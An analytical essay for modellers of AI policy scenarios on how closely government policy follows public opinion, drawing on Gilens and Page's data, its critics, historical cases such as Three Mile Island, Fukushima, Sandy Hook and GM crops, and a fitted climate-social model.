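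Gilens and Page found that the views of median-income Americans, affluent Americans and interest groups each predicted policy when tested separately. When all three were in one regression, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for median-income Americans. As support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the predicted chance of a policy change rose from 18% to 45%. The chance stayed near 30% however many median-income Americans supported the change. On this account, ordinary people often get their way, but only because richer people want the same thing. If that is right, most AI scenarios are wrong to show policy responding to the general public.

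A regression struggles to tell whether a government is following the median citizen or the affluent because their views are so similar. The correlation between them is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated data in which the median citizen's true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, but the method still estimated it at essentially zero in over 20% of trials. He also found that the model predicted almost the same number of policy changes when the two groups' coefficients were swapped.

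Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, counted how often each income group got the outcome it wanted, rather than using regression. Majorities of middle-income and rich people agreed on 89.6% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the rich had an advantage in getting new policies adopted. When only the rich favoured a change, it happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% when only the middle did.

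Peter Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) argues that even when the middle and the rich differ in how strongly they support a policy, they usually like the same policies most. Policy therefore ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle and ignored the rich. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. According to Enns's *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Gilens's reply was that affluent people are twice as likely to see policies they strongly favour adopted. Enns countered that this result came from 5.1% of the data, and that giving the middle the same success rate would change only about 20 outcomes. Neither figure shows who has influence, because a group can get the policy it wants without having caused it.

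### A paradox in the data

Gilens made another argument using only the questions on which income groups differed by more than ten points. On those, policy seemed to follow the affluent and ignore the poor. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that selecting questions this way can produce that result through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

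In the table's invented example, a proposal's chance of passing rises by ten points in both rows when support among the poor rises by twenty.

| Chance of passing when support among the poor is | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals the affluent like more | 40% | 50% | – |
| Proposals the poor like more | – | 30% | 40% |
| Both kinds together, in equal numbers | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the combined row, the chance of passing does not change with support among the poor, as if they had no influence. The row hides the effect of their support because the two kinds of proposal start from different chances of passing, perhaps due to lobbying or politicians' own preferences.

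Enns then simulated data in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence. Gilens's method still gave a coefficient of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 in the real data. But correcting for the paradox doesn't prove that influence is equal, because in further simulations where only one group mattered, the corrected method wrongly indicated that both did. Enns concludes that researchers can't separate the income groups' influence with these data.

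Analyses of the 1,779 questions can still separate the public as a whole from interest groups, because interest groups' positions have little to do with public opinion. In a model that included both, each strongly predicted policy, with coefficients of 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for interest groups on comparable scales. This is the best current reading of the data, though Enns acknowledges that nobody can know whether it is the true model.

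### Treating the public as one body

A modeller can reasonably treat rich and middle-income people as a single public on most issues, because the majorities in both groups usually agree. The same goes for men and women, whose views correlate at 0.93 in Gilens's data. But Enns and Wlezien report in *Who Gets Represented?* that high and low earners differ by more than thirty points on welfare spending, though hardly at all on the environment or crime. The income gap may be similarly large on payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI, and as small on AI safety rules as it is on the environment.

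Enns's 2015 article found much more potential for unequal representation between strong Democrats and strong Republicans than between income groups.

A model of a particular law also needs data on public opinion about that law, because a score that combines issues can hide extreme views. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman 2015) shows that an ideology score built from many questions measures how consistently someone takes the liberal or conservative side, not how moderate their views are. For example, a person who wants to ban new data centres and abolish every rule on AI models would look like a centrist on a single scale of support for AI regulation.

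The studies provide little evidence about the very rich. Gilens's affluent Americans had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, far below the income of an AI company's owner. The data include companies only as interest groups, which tend to defend the status quo. Among the 1,357 proposals on which at least one group took a side, most of those groups opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%. A model that includes the public and the government but not industry omits an influence about as strong as the public's.

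### Salience and party leaders

Policy follows opinion more closely on salient issues. Page and Shapiro found the closest agreement there, and *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up to Lax and Phillips, describes the same pattern as a key implication of their work. Pollsters also tend to ask about policies that are already in the news, so the averages in these studies come mostly from fairly salient issues. A modeller who applies them to an obscure technical standard will probably overestimate the public's influence. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued long ago that business groups are most likely to prevail over ordinary citizens when few people are paying attention.

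Cues from party leaders, by contrast, make the link between opinion and policy look stronger than it is. Zaller argues that attentive voters take many of their positions from politicians they trust. If a president backs an AI law, supporters come to favour it and Congress then passes it, policy will appear in the data to follow opinion even though both followed the president. Gilens and Page acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of influence on what people want. A model that includes leaders' messages should give opinion a smaller independent effect than one that leaves them out.

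### Other democracies and China

Evidence from other democracies is just as disputed. AcaWiki's *Political Inequality in Affluent Democracies* summarises research by Larry Bartels that found middle- and lower-income citizens badly represented in several rich countries. Enns cites other work which found that policy sometimes follows the views of middle-income or even poor citizens more closely than those of the rich, depending on factors such as the state or region, the policy and the party in power. Most studies of this kind face the same problem, which is that the groups they compare have similar views.

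Scenarios must also cover China, where voters cannot remove an unresponsive government through competitive elections. Enns notes that even authoritarian regimes take public opinion into account, and studies in China suggest when. In 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu published an experiment in which they sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied. Counties were considerably more likely to reply if the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials, but claiming to be a loyal Communist Party member made no difference. Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts had found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together to act.

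Both results suggest that Chinese officials worry less about average opinion than about organised action and their own superiors. Granovetter's thresholds may therefore be a better starting point for China than assuming that policy responds steadily to public concern. But answering a welfare request is very different from setting national AI policy. Neither study gives a value for β, so using either the American value or zero in a model of China would be a guess.

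### From familiar issues to AI

Even within the United States, estimates of how closely policy follows opinion on familiar issues may not apply to AI. People had decades to form views on issues such as defence and abortion. They knew roughly what current policy was, and the parties had taken sides on most of these issues. Many people have no settled view on licensing AI models, so their survey answers may depend more on that week's news.

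The type of policy matters too. Congress can raise a budget by 2% in response to a small change in opinion, but creating an AI regulator is a yes-or-no decision. Gilens's data are closer to the second case, since they record whether a specific change happened. Their four-year window is long for fast scenarios, although most of the changes came within two years. None of the policies studied could alter public opinion or the balance of military power as quickly as advanced AI might.

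These differences don't all affect the link between opinion and policy in the same direction, so they are a reason to widen the range rather than move it up or down. Unsettled opinions weaken the link, while a sudden crisis could strengthen it by making AI far more salient than a typical issue in the data.

### A defensible range

The most useful figures for a modeller are the simplest ones from the 1,779 questions, which Gilens and Page and Bashir report.

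| Proposals for a change in federal policy | Share that happened within four years |
|---|---|
| All proposals | 33% |
| Neither median-income nor affluent Americans favoured it | 23% |
| A narrow majority of the public favoured it | About 30% |
| 80% of the public favoured it | About 43% |
| At least 80% of median-income Americans favoured it | 47% |
| At least 80% of affluent Americans favoured it | 52% |

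One equation summarises the pattern:

odds of adoption = A × (odds of support)^β

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 80% support means odds of 4. When Gilens analysed each income group separately, β was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. If a proposal that divides the public evenly has a 30% chance of adoption, A is 0.43, and raising support to 80% lifts that chance to 40% with the lower β and 46% with the higher. The table's 43% is midway between these two figures.

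A β of 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore a sensible starting range for forecasting a specific, fairly salient American law. An AI law with 64% support, equal to the share of Americans who say AI is developing too fast, would have a 34–36% chance of passing within four years, barely above the base rate of 33%. Support for a particular law could be much lower than general worry about AI, and lobbying could matter more than either. In Gilens and Page's model, moving from strong opposition to strong support among interest groups raised a policy's chance of adoption from 16% to 47%.

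The range describes how well opinion predicts policy, not how much it affects policy. A modeller estimating an effect, such as how much a campaign to raise public concern would achieve, should also try a β of zero. A conclusion that holds at 0, 0.3 and 0.5 doesn't depend on this dispute. But zero is a poor best guess for the public as a whole, given Page and Shapiro's evidence on timing and Enns's reanalysis.

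Several common modelling choices fall outside the range. One is to assume that a law passes once a majority supports it, since even changes with 80% support were adopted only 43% of the time. Another is to assume that governments routinely respond within months. If the 43% were spread evenly over four years, the chance of adoption would be about 13% a year, and even if every change came in the first two years, it would be about 25% a year. A model in which the government responds equally to demands for action and demands for inaction is also wrong for the United States, where whoever wants to keep the status quo has the advantage.

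The same data also count against confident forecasts of any kind. Gilens and Page's full model, which includes citizens, the affluent and interest groups, explains only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster who gave every proposal the base rate of 33% would have an average squared error of about 0.22. Even on the cases used to fit it, the full model would reduce this to about 0.20 at best. A modeller who raises the chance of a specific law from 10% to 90% because public opinion has shifted needs a reason from outside these studies, such as a crisis unlike anything in the data.

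## Historical episodes as tests of a simple model

Statistics on hundreds of policies give an average, but a scenario usually concerns one shock and the law that may follow it. There are many historical examples of such shocks, and they seem to support opposite conclusions. People who expect an AI disaster to bring strict regulation can cite German nuclear power after Fukushima, while sceptics can cite American gun laws after the Sandy Hook school shooting.

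A simple rule makes such cases comparable: a shock raises concern, more than half the people in a national survey come to favour a change, and the government makes that change within four years, the window Gilens used for American policy. If no majority forms, the rule predicts no change. Five well-known episodes give six cases, because genetically modified crops count once for Europe and once for the United States.

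| Case | The rule's prediction | What happened | Least added detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power after 1979 | No change | No ban, but no new reactor orders | Prior trend |
| German nuclear power after 2011 | Exit | Exit | Party competition |
| US nuclear weapons freeze, 1982–83 | Freeze | No freeze | Veto point: the president |
| US background checks after 2012 | Wider checks | No new law | Veto point: 60 votes in the Senate |
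| Genetically modified crops in Europe after 1996 | Restriction | Restriction | None |
| Genetically modified crops in the US after 2000 | Restriction | Expansion | Salience |

The last column gives the smallest addition that would have corrected the rule or, in the two nuclear power cases, explained what the rule leaves out. The rule is right about policy in three of the six cases, while always predicting no change would have been right in four. The rule's average squared error is 0.50, compared with 0.22 for assigning every case a 33% chance of change, the base rate for American policy proposals.

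### Three Mile Island and the trend before it

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania leaked radiation. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the following months. Before the accident, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points in Harris's surveys. The lead fell to one point just afterwards and recovered to 19 by August. Opponents moved ahead twice in October and November, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters led again, by 12 points. Only 15–20% of Americans wanted to close every plant.

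After the Three Mile Island accident, no lasting majority of Americans opposed nuclear power, and the government did not ban it. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. American utilities ordered no new reactors from 1979 to 2003, but this does not by itself show that the accident stopped the industry without legal intervention.

The yearly figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* make that conclusion doubtful. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978. Orders had therefore fallen by 95% before the accident, and utilities had cancelled 53 earlier orders. A modeller who compares 1980 with 1973 instead of 1978 will blame the accident for the loss of 42 orders a year instead of two. Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998) lists slower growth in electricity demand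 among the industry's troubles.

Opinion had also begun to shift. In October 1978, Harris found for the first time that most people opposed a nuclear plant in their own community, by 56% to 35%. When another pollster repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed.

A modeller needs to include at least the trend before the accident, because a model that starts on the day of a shock will attribute to the shock any change that was already under way. The earlier trend doesn't prove that the accident had no effect, since orders might have recovered if it hadn't happened.

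### One accident, many governments

The March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant is an unusually useful test because many governments responded to the same event. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2017) describes how some countries phased out nuclear power or brought an existing phase-out forward, some reduced their reliance on it, and others kept or expanded their programmes. Electricity prices, financing and competition from other fuels also influenced these decisions. Two months after the accident, *Post Fukushima, Germany and Italy lead retreat from nuclear energy* (Yurman, 2011) listed Russia and Turkey among the countries going ahead. The size of the accident can't explain the different responses, because it was the same for every government. Distance doesn't explain them either, since Germany retreated from nuclear power although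 it is much farther from Japan than Russia is.

The rule correctly predicts the German exit but gets the order of events wrong. Most Germans already opposed nuclear power, with 76% against it in a February 2011 poll cited by the University of Texas at Austin (2014). A centre-left government had adopted a phase-out a decade earlier, and in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the reactors' lives by eight to twelve years against the wishes of most voters.

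Three days after the Fukushima accident, Merkel suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes. Germany closed eight reactors almost immediately, and that summer its parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. A majority already opposed nuclear power, but the accident made ignoring it more dangerous politically. Support for the anti-nuclear Greens surged, and the main opposition party also wanted an exit. To explain the timing, a model therefore needs to include at least party competition, because rivals were ready to win votes on the issue and had a plan that Germany had already tried.

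In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, a comparison of 12 democracies, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017) similarly suggest that an event like the Fukushima disaster is more likely to change policy when intense protest matches the public's views and has the backing of major political allies. They offer this as a hypothesis drawn from those 12 countries, so the same countries can't also be used to test it.

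Later events in Germany show the weakness of a yes-or-no outcome. In a 2016 poll for a green power company, 70% of Germans still agreed with the nuclear phase-out (Clean Energy Wire, *Majority of Germans still in favour of nuclear phase-out*, 2016). After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas supplies fell, 78% wanted to keep the last three plants running until the summer of 2023 (Graphic News, *Energy Crisis*, 2022). The plants closed in April 2023, a few months later than planned but a few months earlier than the majority wanted, so it's hard to say whether the rule passed.

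### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980, American peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. No single shock set off the campaign for this "freeze", though President Ronald Reagan's arms build-up added to the alarm. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour of the freeze and 20% against. Nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that held a vote.

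Congress gave the freeze partial support. In August 1982, after heavy White House lobbying, the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 for a milder resolution backed by Reagan (The Christian Science Monitor, *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*). The following May it approved a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The text was not binding, and Reagan's supporters had added a clause ending any freeze that did not lead to arms reductions within a set time (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). The Senate then rejected a similar resolution. Senators who wanted to seem in favour of arms control had a safer option, since a rival resolution that let new American missiles go to Europe first already had 61 sponsors (Time, *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*).

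Adding one veto point to the rule is enough to correct it. A nuclear freeze needed a president willing to negotiate it, and Reagan was not. It also needed Soviet agreement. The freeze's low salience helps explain why Reagan could hold out. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform and still lost the presidential election, so many of its supporters must have voted on something else.

Whether the movement had any influence is still disputed. Wittner argues that it did. In April 1982, soon after the resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. In late 1983, as protests spread, he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Congress also withheld money for the new MX missile in December 1982. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) calls this the first successful rebellion against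 a major weapons programme in American history.

The timing of the agreements counts against Wittner. The large reductions came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the American movement was already fading. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed the movement's ideas, and Gorbachev acknowledged a debt to anti-war groups. But politicians have reasons to flatter popular movements, and nobody can observe how the 1980s would have gone with Gorbachev and no freeze campaign. It is well established that the campaign failed to get a freeze, but not whether it had wider influence, so a modeller shouldn't calibrate anything to that influence.

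### Background checks after Sandy Hook

In December 2012, a gunman killed children and staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Two months later, the Pew Research Center (2013) found that Americans favoured background checks on private gun sales and sales at gun shows by 83% to 15%. On 17 April 2013, a proposal to extend checks to gun shows and online sales failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed (WHYY's *Toomey background check amendment fails in Senate*). Congress had still not passed it four years later.

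The 60-vote threshold is the smallest addition that corrects the rule. With a simple majority, the proposal would have passed the Senate, though it would still have needed the House's agreement. The threshold protects existing law from changes in either direction. PBS's *Senate blocks expanded gun sale background checks* reports that an amendment to make states honour one another's permits for concealed guns failed under the same requirement on the same day. Including the threshold adds little complexity to an AI scenario that depends on a new American statute, and it doesn't make the scenario less accurate when a bill has wide support, as the DEFIANCE Act did in the Senate.

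The threshold doesn't explain why 46 senators voted no. A commentary in Brookings' *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin* (2013) attributes their votes to fear of interest groups that represent about 10% of the public. But the senators may have been following opinion in their own states. After the vote, the Pew Research Center (2013) found 47% of Americans angry or disappointed and 39% happy or relieved, a narrower gap than 83 to 15. In states where both senators had voted no, more people were pleased (46%) than upset (37%).

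The public's reaction looked much more like its answer to a general question, on which 50% prioritised gun control and 46% gun rights. Some people who favour checks in principle apparently did not want this bill or did not trust its sponsors. The wording of the question also mattered. Gallup's *Americans Wanted Gun Background Checks to Pass Senate* (2013) found that 65% thought the Senate should have passed the measure and 29% did not.

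These explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If lobbying defeated the bill, a popular AI law would be safest when no strong industry opposed it. If senators were following their own voters' general party loyalties, the law would be safest while AI remained a nonpartisan issue.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry DNA that scientists have altered directly, for example so that the plants survive weedkiller. Farmers began growing them commercially on a large scale in 1996. Europe soon restricted them, while the United States let farmers grow them widely.

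In Europe, the closest thing to a shock was the arrival of American GM soybeans and maize in late 1996, when the public was already anxious about mad cow disease. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* reports that the European Union required labels on GM soybeans and maize in 1997, and that its environment ministers backed a moratorium on new approvals in June 1999. The moratorium came within the rule's four years. Later rules were stricter, and 19 countries opted out of growing GM crops after a 2015 law allowed them to (DTN Progressive Farmer's *Gene Revolution Turns 25* (2021)).

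As in Germany, much of the opposition came before the shock. In a 1995 survey, 85% of Swedes, 60% of Austrians and 57% of Germans called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 21% of Americans.

A majority of Americans also came to dislike GM food, so that gap doesn't show that policy on each side simply followed opinion. In 2002, 55% of Americans called it a bad thing, compared with 89% of the French and 81% of Germans, according to the Pew Research Center's *Broad Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods*. A January 1999 poll found that 81% of Americans favoured compulsory labels. The country also had its own scandal in 2000, when a GM maize approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells. Congress considered a labelling bill, but GM crops continued to spread. The share of American soybean land planted with weedkiller-resistant varieties rose from 17% in 1997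 to 68% in 2001 and 96% in 2025 (USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*).

Adding salience, or how prominent an issue is in people's minds, is the smallest change that corrects the simple model. In August 1999, only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food. Stephan (2012) reports in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* that just 1–2% of people named GM ingredients as a top concern when surveys asked an open question about food labels. Neither party had much reason to take up the issue, since majorities of both Democrats and Republicans disliked GM food. American opinion on AI is similar today, with majorities in both parties worried. Agreement between the parties removes an obstacle to a law, but it can also leave neither party with much reason to push for one.

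Specifying whether a product needs approval before sale would correct the rule equally well. European law required approval before anyone could sell a GM crop, and member states could object. American regulators treated most GM crops as equivalent to ordinary ones. Delay and disagreement therefore kept GM crops out of Europe and let them spread in the United States. Under a licensing system, veto points are obstacles to the technology, though modellers tend to think of them as obstacles to regulation. An AI scenario needs to state what companies may do while politicians are still debating the rules.

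Organised interests also mattered in Europe, although farmers' unions and biotechnology companies, which mostly favoured GM crops, lost. Stephan describes how campaigners pressured a few large supermarket chains, which feared boycotts. Several British chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products without waiting for a ban, much as X restricted Grok before any new law.

Europe has since relaxed part of its position. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a law on plants made with newer genetic techniques. According to the European Commission, regulators will treat plants with limited changes much like conventional ones, while more complex modifications will stay under the existing GM rules. A modeller who looked only at the first four years would have thought the restrictions were permanent.

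### Too many explanations for six cases

Each of the rule's failures now has a plausible repair, but such repairs would be easy to find even if none of the added details mattered. Suppose that salience, veto points, organised interests, party competition and prior trends were all irrelevant, and that a coin toss decided whether each was present in a given case. The chance that at least one of the five would be present in any one failure is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. A modeller who could pick a different detail each time would have a 91% chance of "explaining" all three failures. If a single detail had to be present in all three failures and absent from all three successes, or the reverse, the chance would drop to about 15%.

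One rule comes close to fitting all six cases. Policy changes when a majority wants change and nobody with the power to block it is determined to do so. Reagan blocked the freeze, 46 senators blocked background checks, and Merkel gave way.

But this version is almost useless for forecasting. According to DW, Merkel said in 2006 that it was absurd to close technologically safe nuclear plants. The day before the Fukushima accident, any careful forecaster would have listed her as a determined opponent of an early exit. The rule fits Germany only because the modeller knows she changed her mind. A detail helps a forecast only if someone can measure it in advance. The 60-vote threshold meets that condition, and so do reactor orders in the years before an accident.

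Three failures are also too few to show that the rule is wrong on average. Under the formula in the previous section, the freeze, with 72% support, had a 37–41% chance of adoption, and background checks, with 83% support, had a 41–48% chance. If the 55% of Americans who disliked GM food all wanted restrictions, those had a 31–32% chance. If the three cases were independent, all three changes would fail 21–26% of the time. The episodes confirm that a large majority doesn't always get its way, but they can't show how often it does.

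### Famous cases are not a fair sample

A different choice of episodes would have made the rule look much better. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* lists several occasions when American policy followed public alarm. In 1970, President Richard Nixon and a likely rival, Senator Edmund Muskie, competed to propose the strictest limits on car emissions. In 1980, Congress created the Superfund clean-up programme in response to fear of toxic waste sites such as Love Canal. In 1989, a campaign against Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, led to a ban despite weak evidence of danger. Testing the rule on these three episodes would suggest that American governments respond to alarm quickly, and sometimes too much.

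People remember these cases because a law followed, and they remember the vote on background checks because it was surprising that none did, so the remembered cases are not a representative sample. In an invented example, 100 shocks each produce a majority for change, and policy follows in 40. If historians write about half of the 40 successes but only a tenth of the 60 failures, their books will contain 20 successes and six failures. A modeller who relies on those books will estimate the success rate at 77%, when it is actually 40%. If historians instead favour shocking failures, the estimate will be too low.

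Most missing cases are probably dull, such as an accident that caused alarm for a month and led to a committee hearing but nothing more. These cases may matter most for AI, because a forecaster has to judge each new incident before knowing whether it will become famous.

### What hindsight does to the evidence

Knowing the outcome also affects how people describe a case. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, use Three Mile Island as an example of how one visible failure can harden scepticism and slow a technology for decades. They write that public sentiment took more than forty years to recover. Later polls are broadly consistent with this. Gallup (2019) found Americans split 49–49 on nuclear energy, and Bisconti Research (2026), a specialist nuclear pollster, found 77% in favour, though the two may not have asked the same question.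 But the example leaves out the fall in orders and the shift in opinion that came before the accident. People attribute the whole decline to the accident because it is the event they remember.

Luo and colleagues' main argument about evidence is that policy simulations are hard to validate because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice. Their own example has the same problem, since nobody can observe how 1979 would have gone without the accident.

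Hindsight can also influence choices that seem technical, such as which poll question to use. Resources for the Future found that the wording of poll questions about safety could shift opposition to new nuclear plants by 40 points. Between 67% and 75% of Americans approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered. Applied to that question, the rule would have predicted a pause, and regulators issued no full-power operating licences in 1979, before issuing two in 1980. The rule predicts no change if it is applied to Harris's question about building more plants, and either prediction can count as a success.

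The same goes for gun control, where a modeller who knows the bill failed can choose the poll question that split 50–46 over the one that split 83–15. The length of the window also affects the result. Wittner writes that by the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. With a window of ten years instead of four, the freeze would count as a success for the rule rather than a failure.

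### Fixing the rule before choosing the cases

The best protection is to write the rule down, with all its definitions, before looking up any outcomes. A modeller studying nuclear accidents might specify these points in advance:

- **Shocks:** every accident above a set level on the international severity scale, whether or not anyone remembers it.
- **Cases:** every country that had reactors at the time, including those where nothing happened.
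- **Opinion:** the national survey closest to a fixed date after the accident, with a stated choice of question.
- **Outcome:** a change in the law on new or existing reactors within four years, with a rule for partial changes such as Germany's delay in 2023.

Choosing cases by their shock rather than their outcome means including those where little changed. It also produces more cases, but they are not all independent. Thirty countries reacting to Fukushima were reacting to the same accident and to one another. A fair held-out test would calibrate the rule on earlier accidents and test it on the responses to Fukushima, rather than, for example, calibrating it on Germany's response and testing it on Italy's.

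The modeller can then add details one at a time, keeping each only if it reduces the error on the held-out cases. The modeller should drop even a plausible detail if it improves the fit only on the original cases. With few cases, this test will sometimes exclude a real influence. For forecasting, that is usually a better mistake than keeping an unnecessary detail, which makes the modeller more confident and less accurate.

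A single case can also test an explanation, if the explanation implies something that nobody has yet checked. Many Americans suspected that Europe restricted GM crops to protect its farmers. If so, the farmers should have gained. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* found no such gain. Europe grew only 6–12% of the soybeans it used and needed imports mostly for animal feed, so the restrictions probably made its farmers' feed more expensive. This check is better evidence against the protectionist explanation than another famous case would be.

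Hindsight is the hardest problem to remove. Researchers can ask people to judge a case using only documents from before the decision, but this won't work for Fukushima or Sandy Hook because everyone knows what happened. Obscure cases are better, and cases that haven't ended are better still. For example, the House of Representatives has until this Congress ends in January 2027 to vote on the DEFIANCE Act, and a modeller who records a probability and the reasons for it now can't adjust either later. But such forecasts accumulate slowly, which is one reason to fit models to long yearly records of opinion and policy, as researchers have done for climate change.

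## A climate policy model fitted to past opinion and policy

In 2022 Frances Moore, a climate economist at the University of California, Davis, and five colleagues published *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate-social system* in *Nature*. In their model, the weather people notice affects the policies their governments adopt, and those policies in turn affect the weather. Like the AI Safety Camp model, it consists of quantities linked by feedback loops, but Moore and colleagues fitted part of theirs to past opinion and policy, using a record of only about ten years.

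### From the weather to policy and back

*How to model society's response to climate change* (Moore, 2022) describes six linked components: opinion, perception of the weather, policy, individual behaviour, emissions and the climate.

Support for climate policy spreads because people tend to conform to others in their social network. It spreads less easily when they mix mainly with people who already agree with them.

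People also learn from the weather, but two biases distort what they learn. They compare the weather with a sense of normal that shifts over about five years, and the climate changes little in that time. They also notice weather that suits their politics, so supporters of climate policy notice hot spells and opponents notice cold ones. Moore explains in Resources' *Fitting Behavior and Politics into Climate Models with Fran Moore* that the two biases together can sustain opposition to climate policy even as the planet warms. She told a UVA Law (2022) podcast that without them, nearly everyone in the model would support climate policy right away.

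The policy component turns opinion into a carbon price. A parameter called status quo bias sets how strongly institutions resist a change in opinion. Policy can also influence opinion, because a new law may signal what behaviour is desirable. Legal scholars call this the expressive force of law.

Individuals in the model can cut their own emissions, for example by eating less meat. The direct effect is small, but people who make such sacrifices become more persuasive when they call for collective action. Their influence can tip the model towards rapid change, though it seldom does under the settings that Moore and colleagues consider realistic.

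A higher carbon price lowers emissions, and how much depends on the cost of clean technology, which falls as people install more of it. Warming also lowers emissions slightly, because slower economic growth reduces them more than extra demand for cooling raises them. Skeptical Science's *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success* cites an estimate that emissions fall by about 3% per degree of warming. A simple climate model then converts emissions into temperature, which changes the weather people experience.

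### Fitting the model to ten years of data

Published research supplied some of the numbers, such as how quickly technology gets cheaper. For many of the social and political ones there was nothing to look up. Moore described how her team dealt with this to the journalist David Roberts, in *Fran Moore on how to represent social change in climate models*. The procedure had five steps:

1. Collect two series: answers to a Pew survey question from about nine rich countries, and those countries' average carbon price.
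2. Take only the components for opinion, perception, behaviour and policy, and start them in about 2010.
3. Run them forward ten years, many times, with a different combination of parameters each time.
4. Compare each run with what happened, and treat the combinations that came closer as more probable.
5. Run the whole model to 2100, using the more probable combinations more often.

A separate calibration used a study of how Sweden's carbon price had affected emissions.

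An invented example shows what step 4 can and can't do. Suppose support for climate policy rose steadily from 50% to 60% over ten years, while the carbon price rose from $10 to $20. In a much simpler model than Moore's, the price rises each year by

r × (S − q)

where S is support, q is the level of support the government needs before it acts, and r is how strongly it then responds. A common way to score a run is to give it a weight of e^(−m²/2), where m is the size of its error divided by the error the modeller considers normal, here $5.

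| r | q | Price after ten years | Weight | Yearly rise if support reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | $15 | 0.61 | $2.50 |
| 20 | 50% | $20 | 1 | $5.00 |
| 40 | 50% | $30 | 0.14 | $10.00 |
| 4 | 30% | $20 | 1 | $1.80 |

The data nearly rule out the third combination, but they can't distinguish the second from the fourth, which both end at exactly $20 and differ by only $2 halfway through the decade. One describes a government that ignores the public until half of it is in favour and then responds strongly, and the other a government that responds early but weakly. If support later reaches 75%, the government that waited raises the price almost three times as fast as the one that responded early.

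### What the 100,000 runs produced

Moore and colleagues ran the full model 100,000 times, and more than 90% of the runs ended with warming between 1.8°C and 3.0°C above pre-industrial levels in 2100. With no climate policy, the model projects 3.9°C of warming by then.

The team then sorted the runs into five clusters with similar paths of policy and emissions. The largest, which they called the modal path, contained slightly less than half of the runs (48%) and reached 2.3°C of warming. In that cluster, governments tighten policy considerably over two decades, and emissions peak in the 2030s and reach zero in about 2080.

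A few runs ended with between 3°C and 4°C of warming. Most people in the surveyed countries already supported climate policy in general, so for warming to get this high, something had to keep that support from becoming policy or keep the policy from working. In some of these runs, people sorted themselves into like-minded groups and opinion stopped changing. In others, institutions barely responded to the public, people failed to notice the warming, or clean technology stayed expensive.

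The parameters behind these failures also explained much of the variation across all the runs. They include how fast opinion spreads, status quo bias, the two biases in how people perceive weather, and the cost and effectiveness of technology. According to UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, a small change in political responsiveness can sometimes set off a cascade that alters emissions for the rest of the century.

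Emissions on the modal path closely resembled countries' Paris Agreement pledges for 2030 and 2050, although Moore and colleagues had not used the pledges to design or calibrate the model. This is encouraging, but governments may break their pledges. The match suggests that the model's projections were similar to what governments expected in about 2021, but it does not show that either was right.

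### When policy should be an outside input

Most climate models take policy as given. A climate modeller picks a path for emissions and calculates the warming, while an energy modeller picks a target, such as 2°C, and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. Some economists calculate the policy within their models, but only by assuming that a single planner sets the best carbon price for the world.

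Researchers still work this way. *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition* (2026) uses actual carbon prices and taxes up to 2025 and then compares three futures, none of which includes public opinion. One freezes policy, one imposes countries' commitments mainly as caps on emissions, and one introduces a common carbon tax that reaches €200 per tonne in 2035.

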